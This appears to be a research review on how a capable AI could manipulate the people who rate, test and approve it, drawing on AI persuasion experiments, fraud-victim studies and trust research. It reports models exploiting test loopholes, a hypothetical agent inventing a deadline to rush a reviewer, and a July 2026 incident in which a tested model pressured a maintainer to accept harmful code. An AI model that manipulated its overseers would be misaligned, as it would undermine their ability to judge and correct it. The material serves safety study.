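# How a capable AI could exploit its overseers' kindness and trust

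## Human overseers and why their judgement can be swayed

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people judge an AI system and act on that judgement. They compare its answers during training, test it, approve or block what it does, and decide whether the public may use it. An overseer is anyone who makes any of these judgements, and an evaluator is an overseer who grades or tests the system's output. Most of these systems run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and answer in fluent prose. So an overseer, unlike an inspector of bridges or boilers, often reads explanations that the system itself wrote, or talks with it.

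An AI system whose aims differ from its developers' could use those conversations to win a decision it should not get. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) lists the people who audit AI systems among the possible targets. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a team that studies such influence. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on that work, Gausen described the person under influence as a weak link in several larger risks, including loss of human control. Trust, empathy, helpfulness and attachment might plausibly make that person easier to influence. Most of what psychologists know about these traits comes from people who never dealt with a capable AI, such as fraud victims, inspectors and auditors.

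### The people who judge AI systems

During training, raters compare two or more answers to the same request and mark the better one, and the developer then trains the model to produce more of what raters preferred. One wrong mark has almost no effect, but thousands of similar ones teach the model a habit, because this training reinforces whatever raters approve of. Some raters chat with the model for several turns before they choose, while others only read finished answers.

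Testers try to find out what a model can do and whether it misbehaves, often before release. AISI, for example, tested an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains that finding out whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance is a much harder scientific problem than measuring its abilities. Testing is also getting harder, because models now more often tell a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, as the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes. If a tester wrongly clears a model, a dangerous ability or tendency goes undiscovered, and everyone who later makes decisions about the model relies on that mistake. Testers may converse with a model for hours, although software and other models now run many of the tests.

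Another kind of overseer reviews actions proposed by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files or sending messages. The reviewer approves or blocks each proposed action. A wrongly approved action takes effect at once, and the reviewer may be unable to undo it, for example when a payment has been sent or harmful code is already running. The exchange with the agent is usually short, but the reviewer relies on an explanation the agent wrote, and a busy reviewer may see a great many of these in a day.

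Managers who decide whether to release a model have the most at stake and the least contact with it. Their mistakes reach every user, and if the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), nobody can recall it. They also have to decide under uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Managers mostly read what testers and staff have written, but this only partly protects them from a persuasive model, because AI now helps to prepare the evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that when the company searched its records for cases in which its Claude models had broken into outside computer systems, a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts,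 and the company used Claude to review them.

### Persuasion and manipulation

An overseer can be right to change their mind. Suppose a tester marks an answer as deceptive, the model points to a line in the log that explains it, and the tester checks the line and withdraws the mark. This is persuasion, because the model gave a reason that the tester could weigh. Manipulation is influence that works by misleading people or by using their emotional or cognitive weaknesses. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) contrasts a model that offers facts to help a person make a sound decision about medical treatment with one that uses fear to push the person into a poor decision.

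Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, draw the line in much the same place, though they use "persuasion" for all influence and treat manipulation as its harmful part. They describe rational persuasion as open about its goals and based on evidence that has to survive the listener's scrutiny, whereas manipulation bypasses that scrutiny. They also distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome, which is useful for thinking about oversight. If an agent invents a deadline to hurry a reviewer into approving a harmless change, the change does no damage, but nobody has really reviewed it, and the next change approved this way may be harmful.

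The line between rational persuasion and other kinds of influence is less clear in practice than in the definitions. A reply that makes thirty factual claims has the form of rational persuasion, but a reader with two minutes cannot weigh them all.

### Sensitivity and response bias

Evaluators can miss deception because they cannot tell deceptive cases from honest ones, or because they are reluctant to call anything deceptive. Psychologists who study judgement measure these two problems separately using signal detection theory, a branch of statistics.

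The theory assumes that every case leaves the evaluator with some degree of suspicion. Honest cases arouse less on average and deceptive cases more, but both vary, so the two bell curves overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves, counted in standard deviations. Response bias is where the evaluator puts the threshold above which suspicion turns into an accusation. With z standing for the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve,

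d′ = z(share of deceptive cases flagged) − z(share of honest cases flagged).

If an evaluator flags 80% of deceptive cases and 20% of honest ones, d′ is about 1.68, because z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84. The threshold lies exactly halfway between the curves. A more trusting colleague has the same d′ but a threshold half a standard deviation higher. The z-scores drop to 0.34 and −1.34, so the colleague flags about 63% of deceptive cases and 9% of honest ones. The table applies both thresholds to 1,000 cases, of which 50 are deceptive.

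| | Stricter evaluator | More trusting evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| Deceptive cases missed, of 50 | 10 | 18 |
| Honest cases wrongly flagged, of 950 | 190 | 85 |
| Correct verdicts overall | 80% | 90% |

The trusting evaluator misses nearly twice as many deceptions as the stricter one but is more accurate overall, because honest cases are so much more common. A company worried about deception would therefore promote the wrong evaluator if it ranked them by accuracy alone. Whether the trusting evaluator's higher threshold for suspecting deception is a fault depends on how much more damage a miss does than a false accusation. With 19 honest cases to every deceptive one, the stricter threshold is best when a miss does 19 times as much damage, and the trusting one is best when it does about eight times as much. A miss may do less than eight times the damage when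 a rater is marking one answer among thousands, but it surely does more when a manager is deciding whether to release a model.

The distinction also affects which remedies work. If a friendly system makes an evaluator reluctant to accuse it, an instruction to be stricter can restore the evaluator's usual threshold for making an accusation. But if the evaluator cannot tell honest work from deceptive work, the same instruction only produces more false accusations.

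### The AI-box games

The worry that an AI could talk its way past a human guard predates the systems that now cause it. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, was arguing with people who thought developers could keep a very powerful AI safe by sealing it in a computer that could only exchange text with its makers. He proposed a game in which he would play the AI and a doubter would play the gatekeeper in a private chat. If the gatekeeper had not agreed to release the AI after at least two hours, Yudkowsky would pay $10, or $20 in the second game.

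The first two games had no agreed rules beyond secrecy and the minimum time. Yudkowsky then wrote a fuller protocol, and says he had already kept to the AI player's part of it:

- The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the agreed time, but may resist by any means, including a flat refusal to be convinced.
- The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats, and wins only if the gatekeeper releases the AI voluntarily. A trick that gets the gatekeeper to type the words does not count.
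- The gatekeeper decides alone and may not consult friends or a committee.
- Neither player reveals what happened, only who won.

Yudkowsky won both games in 2002. He later played three more for larger stakes, won the first and lost the other two.

Three wins in five games is weak evidence. Even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample of humanity, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 15% to 95%. They were not a random sample, because Yudkowsky chose the early opponents for their belief in the sealed box and their claim that they could not imagine being talked out of it. Yudkowsky also played the AI every time, and no actual AI took part. The secrecy is a bigger problem. Without a transcript, nobody can tell whether a gatekeeper gave way to a good argument, to pity, or to something peculiar to the game, so the results don't show which human traits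 matter. Yudkowsky calls them "strictly anecdotal evidence". They do refute the claim that no person who had firmly resolved to refuse would ever give in.

### How persuasive AI systems are now

Researchers can now test AI persuasion with real AI systems instead of a human playing the part. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment to date, run by AISI and several universities. In it, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group that had no such conversation, the average version of the AI moved opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that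 a system combining the most persuasive features they tested would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who were initially opposed.

Chats with these models were clearly more persuasive than 200-word messages written by the same models, by 41% for one model and 52% for another. This is a reason to expect more trouble where overseers talk with a system than where they only read its work. Between 36% and 42% of a chat's effect remained a month later.

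The most effective instruction to the models was to supply facts and evidence. Telling them to appeal to moral values or to listen sympathetically at length worked less well than just asking them to be persuasive, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. On this evidence, warmth and flattery are not the main way to sway people, at least in nine-minute conversations with strangers. A month-long AISI trial of people's bonds with AI, which Gausen describes, suggests that this may change over time.

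The 2025 experiment did not compare AI with human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues did so in 2026, in four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. The AI systems beat ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. Some returned after coaching that let them practise against the AI, and still lost by 4.1 points.

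When the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and messages of about 50 words, it no longer outperformed the coached debaters. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation under these limits, compared with about 37 without them. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very poor at telling accurate claims from false ones. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other party had lied. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity was close to zero, so changing their threshold for suspicion would not have helped them.

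The AI changed participants' actions as well as their opinions. In the last of the four experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while talking with a professional canvasser, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years, raised it by 7 pence.

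Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about politics, and found that the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is fairly reassuring for voters, but less so for overseers, who often decide while the conversation is fresh and whose approval stands even if their opinion later drifts back.

The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues was meant to separate manipulation from honest argument, which none of the evidence above does. In nine experiments, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. A third read cards that favoured one option. The rest talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. For half of these people, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics,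 such as appeals to fear or guilt. For the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive.

In the conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was instructed to use them, and 8.8% did when it was not. The extra manipulation made little difference. On policy, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions. On investments, the manipulative version did better on one measure of four. Effects were weakest on health, where the version without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen a belief that people already held. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of belief, and disparaging other people or groups with more, but these are correlations that the researchers did not correct for the number they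 tested, so they are weak evidence at best.

These results may not fully carry over to overseers. The participants were online volunteers with little to lose and no reason to be on guard, and a professional tester should be harder to persuade. Knowledge seems to help a little. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. But overseers also spend far longer than nine minutes with these systems. The closest evidence on gatekeepers comes from deception games that AISI ran with 16,000 people, who had an incentive to withhold information if their conversation partner was an AI. Gausen reports that the AI systems were still better than humans at getting secrets out of them.

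In at least one case outside the laboratory, a person resisted pressure from a model. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how a model that AISI was testing in July 2026 pressured the maintainer of a real software project to accept harmful code, and the maintainer refused.

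## Who falls for scams: the evidence on victims and older people

The persuasion experiments measured how much an AI sways people on average, and only touched on who is most easily swayed. Fraud researchers have studied that question for years, often with older people, and the deceivers in their data usually wanted real money. There is little evidence that trusting and obliging people lose the most, as common sense suggests, partly because how easily someone falls for a scam is hard to measure.

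### How researchers measure susceptibility

Susceptibility is how likely a person is to fall for a scam that reaches them, and exposure is how often scams reach them. Losses depend on both. Someone who answers half of all scam calls and believes a third of the ones they answer loses money as often as someone who answers a third and believes half, but the second person is easier to deceive.

Most studies are victim surveys, in which researchers ask people whether they have lost money to fraud, then compare the personality, health or habits of those who say yes with those who say no. Many victims say no. *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (Yu, Mottola and colleagues, 2023) explains that older people may not know they were defrauded, may have forgotten it, or may hide it for fear of losing their independence. Even more fraud is missing from official complaints.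 Older Americans reported $2.4 billion in fraud losses for 2024 to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, but the FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) estimates the true losses at between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, depending on the method.

Surveys disagree just as much about how many victims there are. The National Institute of Justice's *Examining Financial Fraud Against Older Adults* (2024) uses a national crime survey of about 51,200 people, in which 1.3% of those aged 60 or over had lost money to fraud in the past year. *Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, 2025) put similar questions to 3,087 adults of all ages online, and 19% said they had. Definitions explain part of the gap, since the crime survey covered seven kinds of fraud and left out people who got their money back. The online sample was also not random. Still,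 when estimates vary more than tenfold, any comparison between victims and non-victims depends heavily on who is counted as a victim.

Victim surveys also fail to separate exposure from susceptibility. InvestmentNews' *Loneliness, risk-taking makes older Americans prime fraud targets, Finra says* (2025) describes a study of 905 people whom US postal inspectors had identified as fraud victims. Those who answered calls from unknown numbers or entered sweepstakes had fallen victim more often. These habits also bring more callers, so they may show nothing about how well a person judges a caller. And most surveys measure traits after the loss, which may well have made victims lonelier, less trusting and less sure of their own memory.

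Credibility ratings avoid some of these problems, because everybody sees the same scams. Beach, Czaja and colleagues (2020), in *Vulnerability to Financial Scams Among Older Adults*, asked people aged 60 and over to rate the credibility of six sample scams from 1 to 10. The scams included an investment offer, a sweepstakes prize and an attempt to get Medicare details. A rating of 1 scored 0 points, 2 to 4 scored 1, and 5 or more scored 2, so totals ran from 0 to 12, with higher totals indicating greater vulnerability. In preliminary results from about 500 people, totals were higher among those who had poorer memory, reasoning or processing speed, and among those who were lonelier, more impulsive, more depressed or less financially literate.

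All six samples were scams, though, so a low score could come from someone who can tell scams from honest offers or from someone who distrusts every offer. In signal detection terms, the total mixes sensitivity with response bias, and separating them would require including honest offers in the set.

Other researchers ask people to describe themselves, which can work worse. In *Mild Cognitive Decline Is a Risk Factor for Scam Vulnerability*, Ueno, Daiku and colleagues (2021) wrote nine statements for older people in Japan, including one about being confident of not getting scammed. Answers to the nine statements were only weakly related, with an internal consistency of 0.34 when researchers usually want at least 0.7, and the team dropped three statements. One of the original nine was about picking up the phone as soon as it rings, which again measures exposure.

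In a simulated scam, researchers send people a harmless imitation and record what they do. The results don't depend on people remembering or admitting that they were fooled, and if the researchers already know the participants, they can compare the responses with traits measured beforehand. But an ethical imitation has to be gentler than a real scam, and it only tests people who pick up the phone or open the email.

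### Comparing victims with non-victims

Judges, Gallant and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Cognition, Personality, and Trust in Fraud Victimization*, surveyed 151 people aged 60 to 90 in southern Ontario, none diagnosed with cognitive impairment. Fifty-one said they had been victims of fraud. The victims rated their own language, memory and attention 0.65 standard deviations lower than the non-victims did. They also scored about 0.37 standard deviations lower on conscientiousness (being careful and organised) and 0.39 lower on honesty-humility (sincerity, fairness and lack of greed).

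The victims were less honest and humble than the non-victims. Judges and colleagues had considered that the opposite might be true, because honest people might expect honesty from others and so be easy to cheat. The researchers suggest that people who care about fairness avoid schemes that look slightly unfair, while others see a chance to get ahead.

In a statistical model that included cognitive ability and both personality traits, only cognitive ability still predicted who had been a victim. Each extra point on the cognitive ability scale (24 to 120) was associated with about 7% lower odds of having been a victim. A person who scores ten points lower therefore has about twice the odds, not the elevenfold risk stated in the paper. Even the smaller figure is uncertain, because participants rated their own abilities, and being scammed could have led victims to rate their memory lower.

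Victims and non-victims did not differ significantly in trust, or in agreeableness, the personality trait that covers being cooperative, polite, trusting and averse to conflict. But the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of either trait, because a sample of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about half a standard deviation or larger.

Larger collections of evidence give little support to the common-sense view. Lacey, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *The Cyberpsychology of Deception*, reviewed 18 studies of real victims published between 2013 and 2023. Impulsivity was the most consistent risk factor, predicting victimhood in four of the five large surveys. (Two of those four report the same numbers of victims and non-victims as each other, so they probably used the same data.) Five studies reported trust as a risk factor, but four of them were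 interview studies, mostly with very few victims, and the fifth was a survey with 26 victims. Almost anyone explaining how a stranger took their money will say they trusted the stranger, but that doesn't show they had more dispositional trust (a general expectation that people are honest and well meaning) than people who avoided being scammed.

In a 2025 study by DeLiema and colleagues, believing in a just world or valuing obedience to authority made no difference to how often people lost money to scams, though the researchers had expected both to raise the risk. After adjustment for age, income and other demographics, 21% of the quarter who most strongly saw the world as unfair had lost money in the past year, compared with 14% of the quarter who held this view least. The figures were the same for the belief that one person's gain in wealth is another's loss. The researchers acknowledge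 that being scammed may have changed these views, which seems quite likely for the belief that the world is unfair.

### A simulated scam in Chicago

To learn what people were like before a scam reached them, researchers need a group they already follow. The Rush Memory and Aging Project has recruited older people around Chicago since 1997 and examines them every year. Its early work on scams used a questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion. *The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults*, a review by Shang, Wu and colleagues (2022), reports that among 639 participants without dementia, susceptibility was higher in those who were older, had lower cognitive ability or well-being, or understood less about money and health. One analysis found a correlation of −0.30 between susceptibility and cognitive ability, so cognitive ability accounts for about 9% of the variation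 in susceptibility.

*Simulating Well-Being and Literacy Interventions to Reduce Elder Scam Susceptibility* (DeLiema and Sur, 2022) used seven years of data from the project to estimate how susceptibility to scams would change if participants' well-being or literacy rose. In this computer simulation, raising well-being reduced susceptibility more than raising literacy did, and even a 10% rise helped. Nobody has yet tested this by raising people's well-being in real life.

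In late 2021 Yu and colleagues tested 644 of the project's members, with an average age of 86, using an imitation of a real scam. The researchers invented a government agency, the "US Retirement Protection Task Force", and contacted participants by post, email and phone about suspicious activity on their retirement and health benefits. They didn't ask for extra consent beforehand, so nobody was on guard. A live agent called each person at most twice.

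The researchers classed 106 people as having fallen for the scam, because they talked to the agent without scepticism or gave away information. Yu and colleagues emphasise that this is 16.4% of participants. However, only 203 people answered the phone or rang the agency themselves, and the scam worked on 52% of them. The other 97 were suspicious and gave nothing away. Most participants were therefore safe only because they never spoke to the agent. A real scam would probably deceive more than 52% of the people it spoke to, since the agency in the study did not exist and the agent put no pressure on anyone.

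Trust and loneliness, which the project had measured separately, barely differed between the people who fell for the scam and those who were suspicious. The difference in trust was about 0.2 standard deviations, and the published figures are compatible with anything from −0.1 to 0.5, which allows for a moderate effect of trust but not a large one. However, the people who fell for the scam were less aware of scams in general and scored lower on a test of financial literacy (72.8% versus 80.0%). When the researchers excluded people with dementia, only the difference in scam awareness held up.

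The experiment also shows how a victim survey can mislead about who is vulnerable. Of the people who fell for the fake agency, 6.7% had reported an earlier fraud, compared with 12.6% of those who were suspicious. The gap could be chance, but past victims may have learned to be careful, or the most easily deceived people may never have noticed their losses.

### People who stop in time

Some people talk to a scammer and still keep their money. In an earlier study also titled *Exposed to Scams*, DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. Because they had all encountered a scam, differences in exposure matter less here, though people who report scams are probably more alert than most. The survey found that 47% had refused to engage, 30% had engaged but lost nothing, and 23% had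 lost money, with a median loss of $600.

People who paid felt more time pressure and intimidation than those who engaged but stopped before paying, and they were more eager to please or impress the swindler. They also found the swindler more official, but this difference is almost circular, since being deceived by a fake official means believing the official is real.

People who lost money felt somewhat lonelier than those who did not, averaging 4.5 compared with 4.0 on a scale from 3 to 9. Among people who engaged with the scam, those who had nobody to consult about the offer were more likely to lose money, and so were those who had somebody but chose not to ask. Consulting someone plausibly protects people, because the second person has not heard the pitch and is under no pressure. However, people who already have doubts may also be more likely to ask.

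Bank staff, shop cashiers or other outsiders tried to stop the scam in a fifth of the cases where someone engaged. The person kept their money in 51% of these cases, which DeLiema and colleagues call promising. But about 57% of everyone who engaged kept their money, with or without such help. The comparison is slightly unfair to cashiers, who usually step in when the victim is about to pay, after the easier cases have dropped out. Still, it means the 51% figure alone isn't evidence that stepping in works.

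Prior knowledge made the biggest difference. Only 9% of people who had already heard of the scam lost money, compared with 34% of those who had not. Hindsight may inflate this gap, because people who spot a scam may mistakenly remember having known about it beforehand. But in the Rush experiment, people who were less aware of scams also fell for the fake agency more often.

### Different scams catch different people

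In the 2019 survey, 47% of people who encountered a fake online shop or seller lost money, compared with 3% of those who encountered a fake tax collector. In *Does One Size Fit All?*, DeLiema, Li and colleagues (2022) divided what appear to be the same survey answers into scams that offer an opportunity, scams that make a threat, fake purchases and phishing (messages that imitate a trusted organisation to obtain personal information).

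Education and confidence with money sometimes go with greater losses to scams. Men, people with higher incomes and people who had been to college lost money more often to opportunity scams, such as bogus investments and prizes. College-educated people were less likely to respond to phishing, though. People short of savings lost more to opportunity scams but responded less often to threat scams, such as a call from a fake tax office, perhaps because they had nothing to pay with. People who thought they were good with money were more likely to lose some to threat scams.

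The effect of loneliness also varied by type of scam. Lonely people were more likely to respond to an opportunity scam, but no more likely to pay once they had responded. In threat and purchase scams, they were more likely to lose money. Only knowing about the scheme beforehand protected people across all four types. Cognitive ability doesn't always protect people either. Ueno and colleagues tested 50 Japanese participants with cognitive decline and found that the more able ones were more vulnerable. They suggest that people with severe decline may not understand a scam well enough to fall for it.

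### Whether older people lose money to fraud more often

Several facts suggest that older people are more vulnerable to scams. According to the FTC, older Americans' reported losses rose fourfold between 2020 and 2024, and the typical loss grows with age, passing $1,600 among people over 80. DeLiema et al. (2018) cite a 2013 survey in which older Americans were more likely to be targeted and more likely to lose money when targeted. In a 2026 survey of 1,696 adults by AARP, an American organisation for people over 50, 41% of those aged 50 and over said they had been victims of fraud, compared with 35% of younger adults. However, that question had no time limit, and older people have had more years in which to be defrauded.

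Studies that count victims over a fixed period mostly find no such difference. In the national crime survey, 1.33% of people aged 60 or over and 1.21% of younger adults had lost money in the past year, a gap well within sampling error. Fletcher (2025), in *FTC Data Insights*, shows that younger adults are more likely than older ones to tell the FTC that they lost money. In a notice reproduced by Compliance Alliance, the FTC suggests that older people may be better at avoiding losses or more willing to report a scam that failed.

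James Toomey, a law professor, tested the question directly in *The Age of Fraud* (2023). In a summary for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2022), Toomey writes that people aged 25 to 35 engaged with scammers three times as much as older adults. The study had about 600 participants and mostly concerned COVID-19 scams. According to a review in the law journal Jotwell, Toomey suggests that years of public warnings may have made older people more wary. *Age differences in trust and fraud* (Yang, Zhang and Yu, 2024) describes another study of COVID-19 scams, which found no age difference in willingness to respond, although older people saw the offers as riskier.

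Many people expect older people to fall for scams more often because laboratory studies show that memory and processing speed decline with age. But Ross, Grossmann and Schryer argued in *Contrary to Psychological and Popular Opinion, There Is No Compelling Evidence* (2014) that psychologists who infer a higher risk of fraud from this decline may underestimate what protects older people in everyday life. Likely examples are experience and more cautious buying habits.

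Older people probably do not fall victim to scams more often than younger people, but they lose more money when they do. They are more at risk from scams such as fake technical support, fake prizes and government impersonation, while younger people lose money more often to shopping, job and investment scams. The main weakness of this evidence is that surveys tend to leave out people with dementia and the very old, who may be the easiest to deceive.

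### AI-written emails to older volunteers

None of these studies involved AI. But for *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with the news agency Reuters to send AI-written phishing emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California. Each person received one to three emails. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked on a link, which took them to a page that explained the study.

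With so few people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 18%. According to the Reuters report, republished by Carrier Management (2025), reporters had picked the nine most convincing emails out of several dozen, which would raise the rate. But the volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which would lower it. The test had no younger group and no emails written by humans, so it can't show that older people are easier to deceive or that AI is better at deceiving.

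The same report offers a rough comparison with people at work. Proofpoint, a security company, found that 5.8% of the millions of test emails its clients sent to their own employees in 2024 fooled the recipient. The older volunteers clicked on 12 of 268 emails, or 4.5%. The emails differed too much for a fair comparison, but these figures give no sign that employees at work are much harder to fool than retired people at home.

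Heiding and Lermen did not report any link between personality and clicking. A professional background is no guarantee against clicking, since those who clicked included a retired accountant and an 85-year-old retired physician. The physician had clicked on an offer of discounts he didn't need and could not explain why. A real phishing email had nearly cost him $200 the previous Christmas.

### The predictors ranked, and what they mean for overseers

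The table ranks the predictors by the size and consistency of their effects. The order is partly a judgement, because the studies report results in units that can't be converted into one another.

| Predictor of falling for a scam | Size of the difference | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing the scheme | 34% lost money, compared with 9% of those who knew it | High: held for all four scam types, and scam awareness mattered in the Rush experiment |
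| Impulsivity | No common measure | High: four of five large surveys, and the ratings by Beach and colleagues |
| Consulting nobody | Not published | Fairly high: three scam types, but all in one survey |
| Low financial literacy | About 0.4 standard deviations in the Rush experiment | Fair: some studies of investment fraud found the reverse |
| Lower cognitive ability | 0.65 standard deviations in Judges and colleagues; correlation of −0.30 in Rush questionnaires | Mixed: unclear in the Rush experiment, reversed in one large survey |
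| Loneliness | 4.5 compared with 4.0 on a scale from 3 to 9 | Mixed: depends on the scam, absent in the Rush experiment |
| Low conscientiousness or honesty-humility | Just under 0.4 standard deviations | Weak: one small study, and no effect once cognitive ability was in the model |
| Trust or agreeableness | About 0.2 standard deviations, not significant | Weak: victims mention trust in interviews, but comparisons do not confirm it |
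| Older age | 1.33% compared with 1.21% a year, not significant | Contradictory |

Much of this evidence applies poorly to people who test and approve AI systems. Few overseers have dementia, and most probably have similar education and ability, which makes cognitive ability a weaker predictor among them. If overseers' scores are spread half as widely as the Rush participants' scores, a correlation of −0.30 would shrink to about −0.16. Overseers also don't stand to win a prize or lose their savings, and their job includes expecting deception, which the Chicago participants had no reason to do.

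In another respect, overseers are worse off than retired consumers because they can't refuse to engage. That is the best defence against fraud, and nearly half the people in the 2019 survey used it. But a tester has to interact with the model under test, and a reviewer has to read an agent's explanation before ruling on its action. Since overseers are almost always exposed, the more relevant figure from Chicago is the 52% of people reached who fell for the scam, not the 16% of everyone on the list. The percentage would surely be different for professionals.

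Of the two most practical protections in the table, knowing the scheme may carry over to AI less well than asking someone else. Knowing the scheme works against swindlers because they use the same few stories on thousands of people. A capable AI could invent a new story for each overseer, so knowing the old ones would help less. Asking a colleague can help even if the overseer does not recognise the story, provided the colleague has not been talking to the same system. It is also easier for an overseer in an office than for a widow alone at home.

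## Trust and gullibility

Fraud victims often say they were too trusting, yet Judges and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between victims and non-victims. Both can be right because "trust" can mean several things, not all of which make a person easier to deceive.

### Trust in people, trust in one party, and gullibility

Rotter's *Interpersonal trust, trustworthiness, and gullibility* (1980) describes dispositional trust as a general expectation that one can rely on what other people say, promise or write. Psychologists measure it by asking how strongly people agree with statements such as "Most people are basically honest". Trust can also be specific to one person, firm or system, and this kind usually comes from experience. Gullibility is a tendency to keep believing despite signs of deceit.

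In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the psychologist Alessandra Teunisse describes a case that shows the difference between trust and gullibility. In 2007 a chartered surveyor in an English village got an email saying he had won £2.7 million in the Spanish lottery. Over two years he spent £50,000 of his own money on fees to release the prize, and he persuaded at least 13 neighbours to lend him more. The surveyor was gullible, since two years of fees without a prize is a clear warning. The neighbours trusted one particular person, a respectable professional they knew, and may well have been neither trusting by nature nor gullible.

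Dispositional trust can also occur without gullibility or any history with the person trusted. For example, a landlord may take every new tenant at their word but act on the first bounced cheque. Someone with little dispositional trust, who suspects banks, doctors and neighbours, may still be gullible enough to buy a miracle cure from an obviously dubious website.

### The argument that trusting people are not easy to fool

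After reviewing earlier studies, Rotter concluded that trusting people are no more gullible than others. His definitions favor this conclusion, because he counts believing others as trust only when there is no clear reason to disbelieve them, which excludes believing an obvious liar. But the conclusion could still be false, since people who readily believe others without evidence might also be slow to notice evidence of a lie. According to Rotter, the studies show that they are not.

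The Japanese psychologist Toshio Yamagishi went further and argued that trust goes with skill at judging people. In *Trust and Social Intelligence*, Yamagishi (2011) argues that trusting people deal with strangers more, so they get more practice at telling who is honest. Distrustful people avoid strangers and learn less, so they do badly when they do deal with one, and the experience confirms their distrust. Skill may also come first, because people who can spot a cheat take less of a risk when they trust others. Yamagishi asked hundreds of Japanese students about two proverbs, one advising people to regard everyone as a thief and the other promising that they will never meet a devil in the social world. About two thirds disagreed with his view and thought that believers in the first proverb were smarter.

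The evidence from games with real money is mixed. In *The Association Between the Level of General Trust and the Judgment Accuracy*, Hashimoto, Maeda and colleagues (2020) gave 107 first-year students in Japan 500 yen each and let them contribute any part of it to their group. The experimenters promised to double the total and divide it equally, so a student could profit by contributing nothing. The students, who had known one another for about three months, then guessed who in their group had contributed at least half.

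The students were right 55% of the time. More trusting students were slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.22), but they did better only at recognising generous people. Trust had almost no correlation (−0.04) with recognising people who had held back, which is the skill an overseer would need. After the researchers adjusted for several things, including how many people each student had called generous, trust had a correlation of 0.22 with that skill too. However, adjusting for that number ties the two skills together. If two students each call eight people generous and one is right about more of those eight, that student must also have made fewer mistakes about the rest.

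In earlier experiments by Yamagishi and Kosugi (1999), classmates were no better than chance at telling who had cheated them. Trusting people did better than others when the game was anonymous, but socially anxious people did better when players could identify one another.

### Carter and Weber's job interviews

*Not Pollyannas* (Carter and Weber, 2010) provides the best-known evidence for Yamagishi's view. Carter and Weber first asked 46 business students which of two equally capable managers should interview applicants at a company that had been hiring dishonest people. One manager expected people to be trustworthy, and the other was suspicious by nature. Thirty-nine students chose the suspicious manager.

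For the main experiment, Carter and Weber filmed other business students in simulated interviews for a real job. They told half to answer truthfully and half to tell at least three substantial lies that would help them get the job. The interviewees thought the interviewer was an expert in lie detection. Each earned $20, plus another $20 if the interviewer believed them. Carter and Weber selected films of four liars and four truth-tellers from a set of 16, then showed them to 29 people who had filled in a trust questionnaire several days earlier.

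The more trusting viewers were better at catching the liars. Trust accounted for 24% of the variation in sensitivity (d′) and was not significantly related to response bias. It correlated at 0.54 with the number of liars caught, but at only 0.12 with the number of truth-tellers recognised. Carter and Weber had predicted this difference, reasoning that people learn more from being cheated than from wrongly doubting someone, a mistake that often goes unnoticed. The less trusting viewers caught fewer liars but were just as confident in their verdicts.

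This is a large effect from a very small study. With 29 viewers, the true correlation between trust and catching liars could be from about 0.2 to 0.75. Having only four liars is at least as serious a problem, because trusting viewers may have been good at reading those four in particular. The researchers had picked them partly because they told more and bigger lies.

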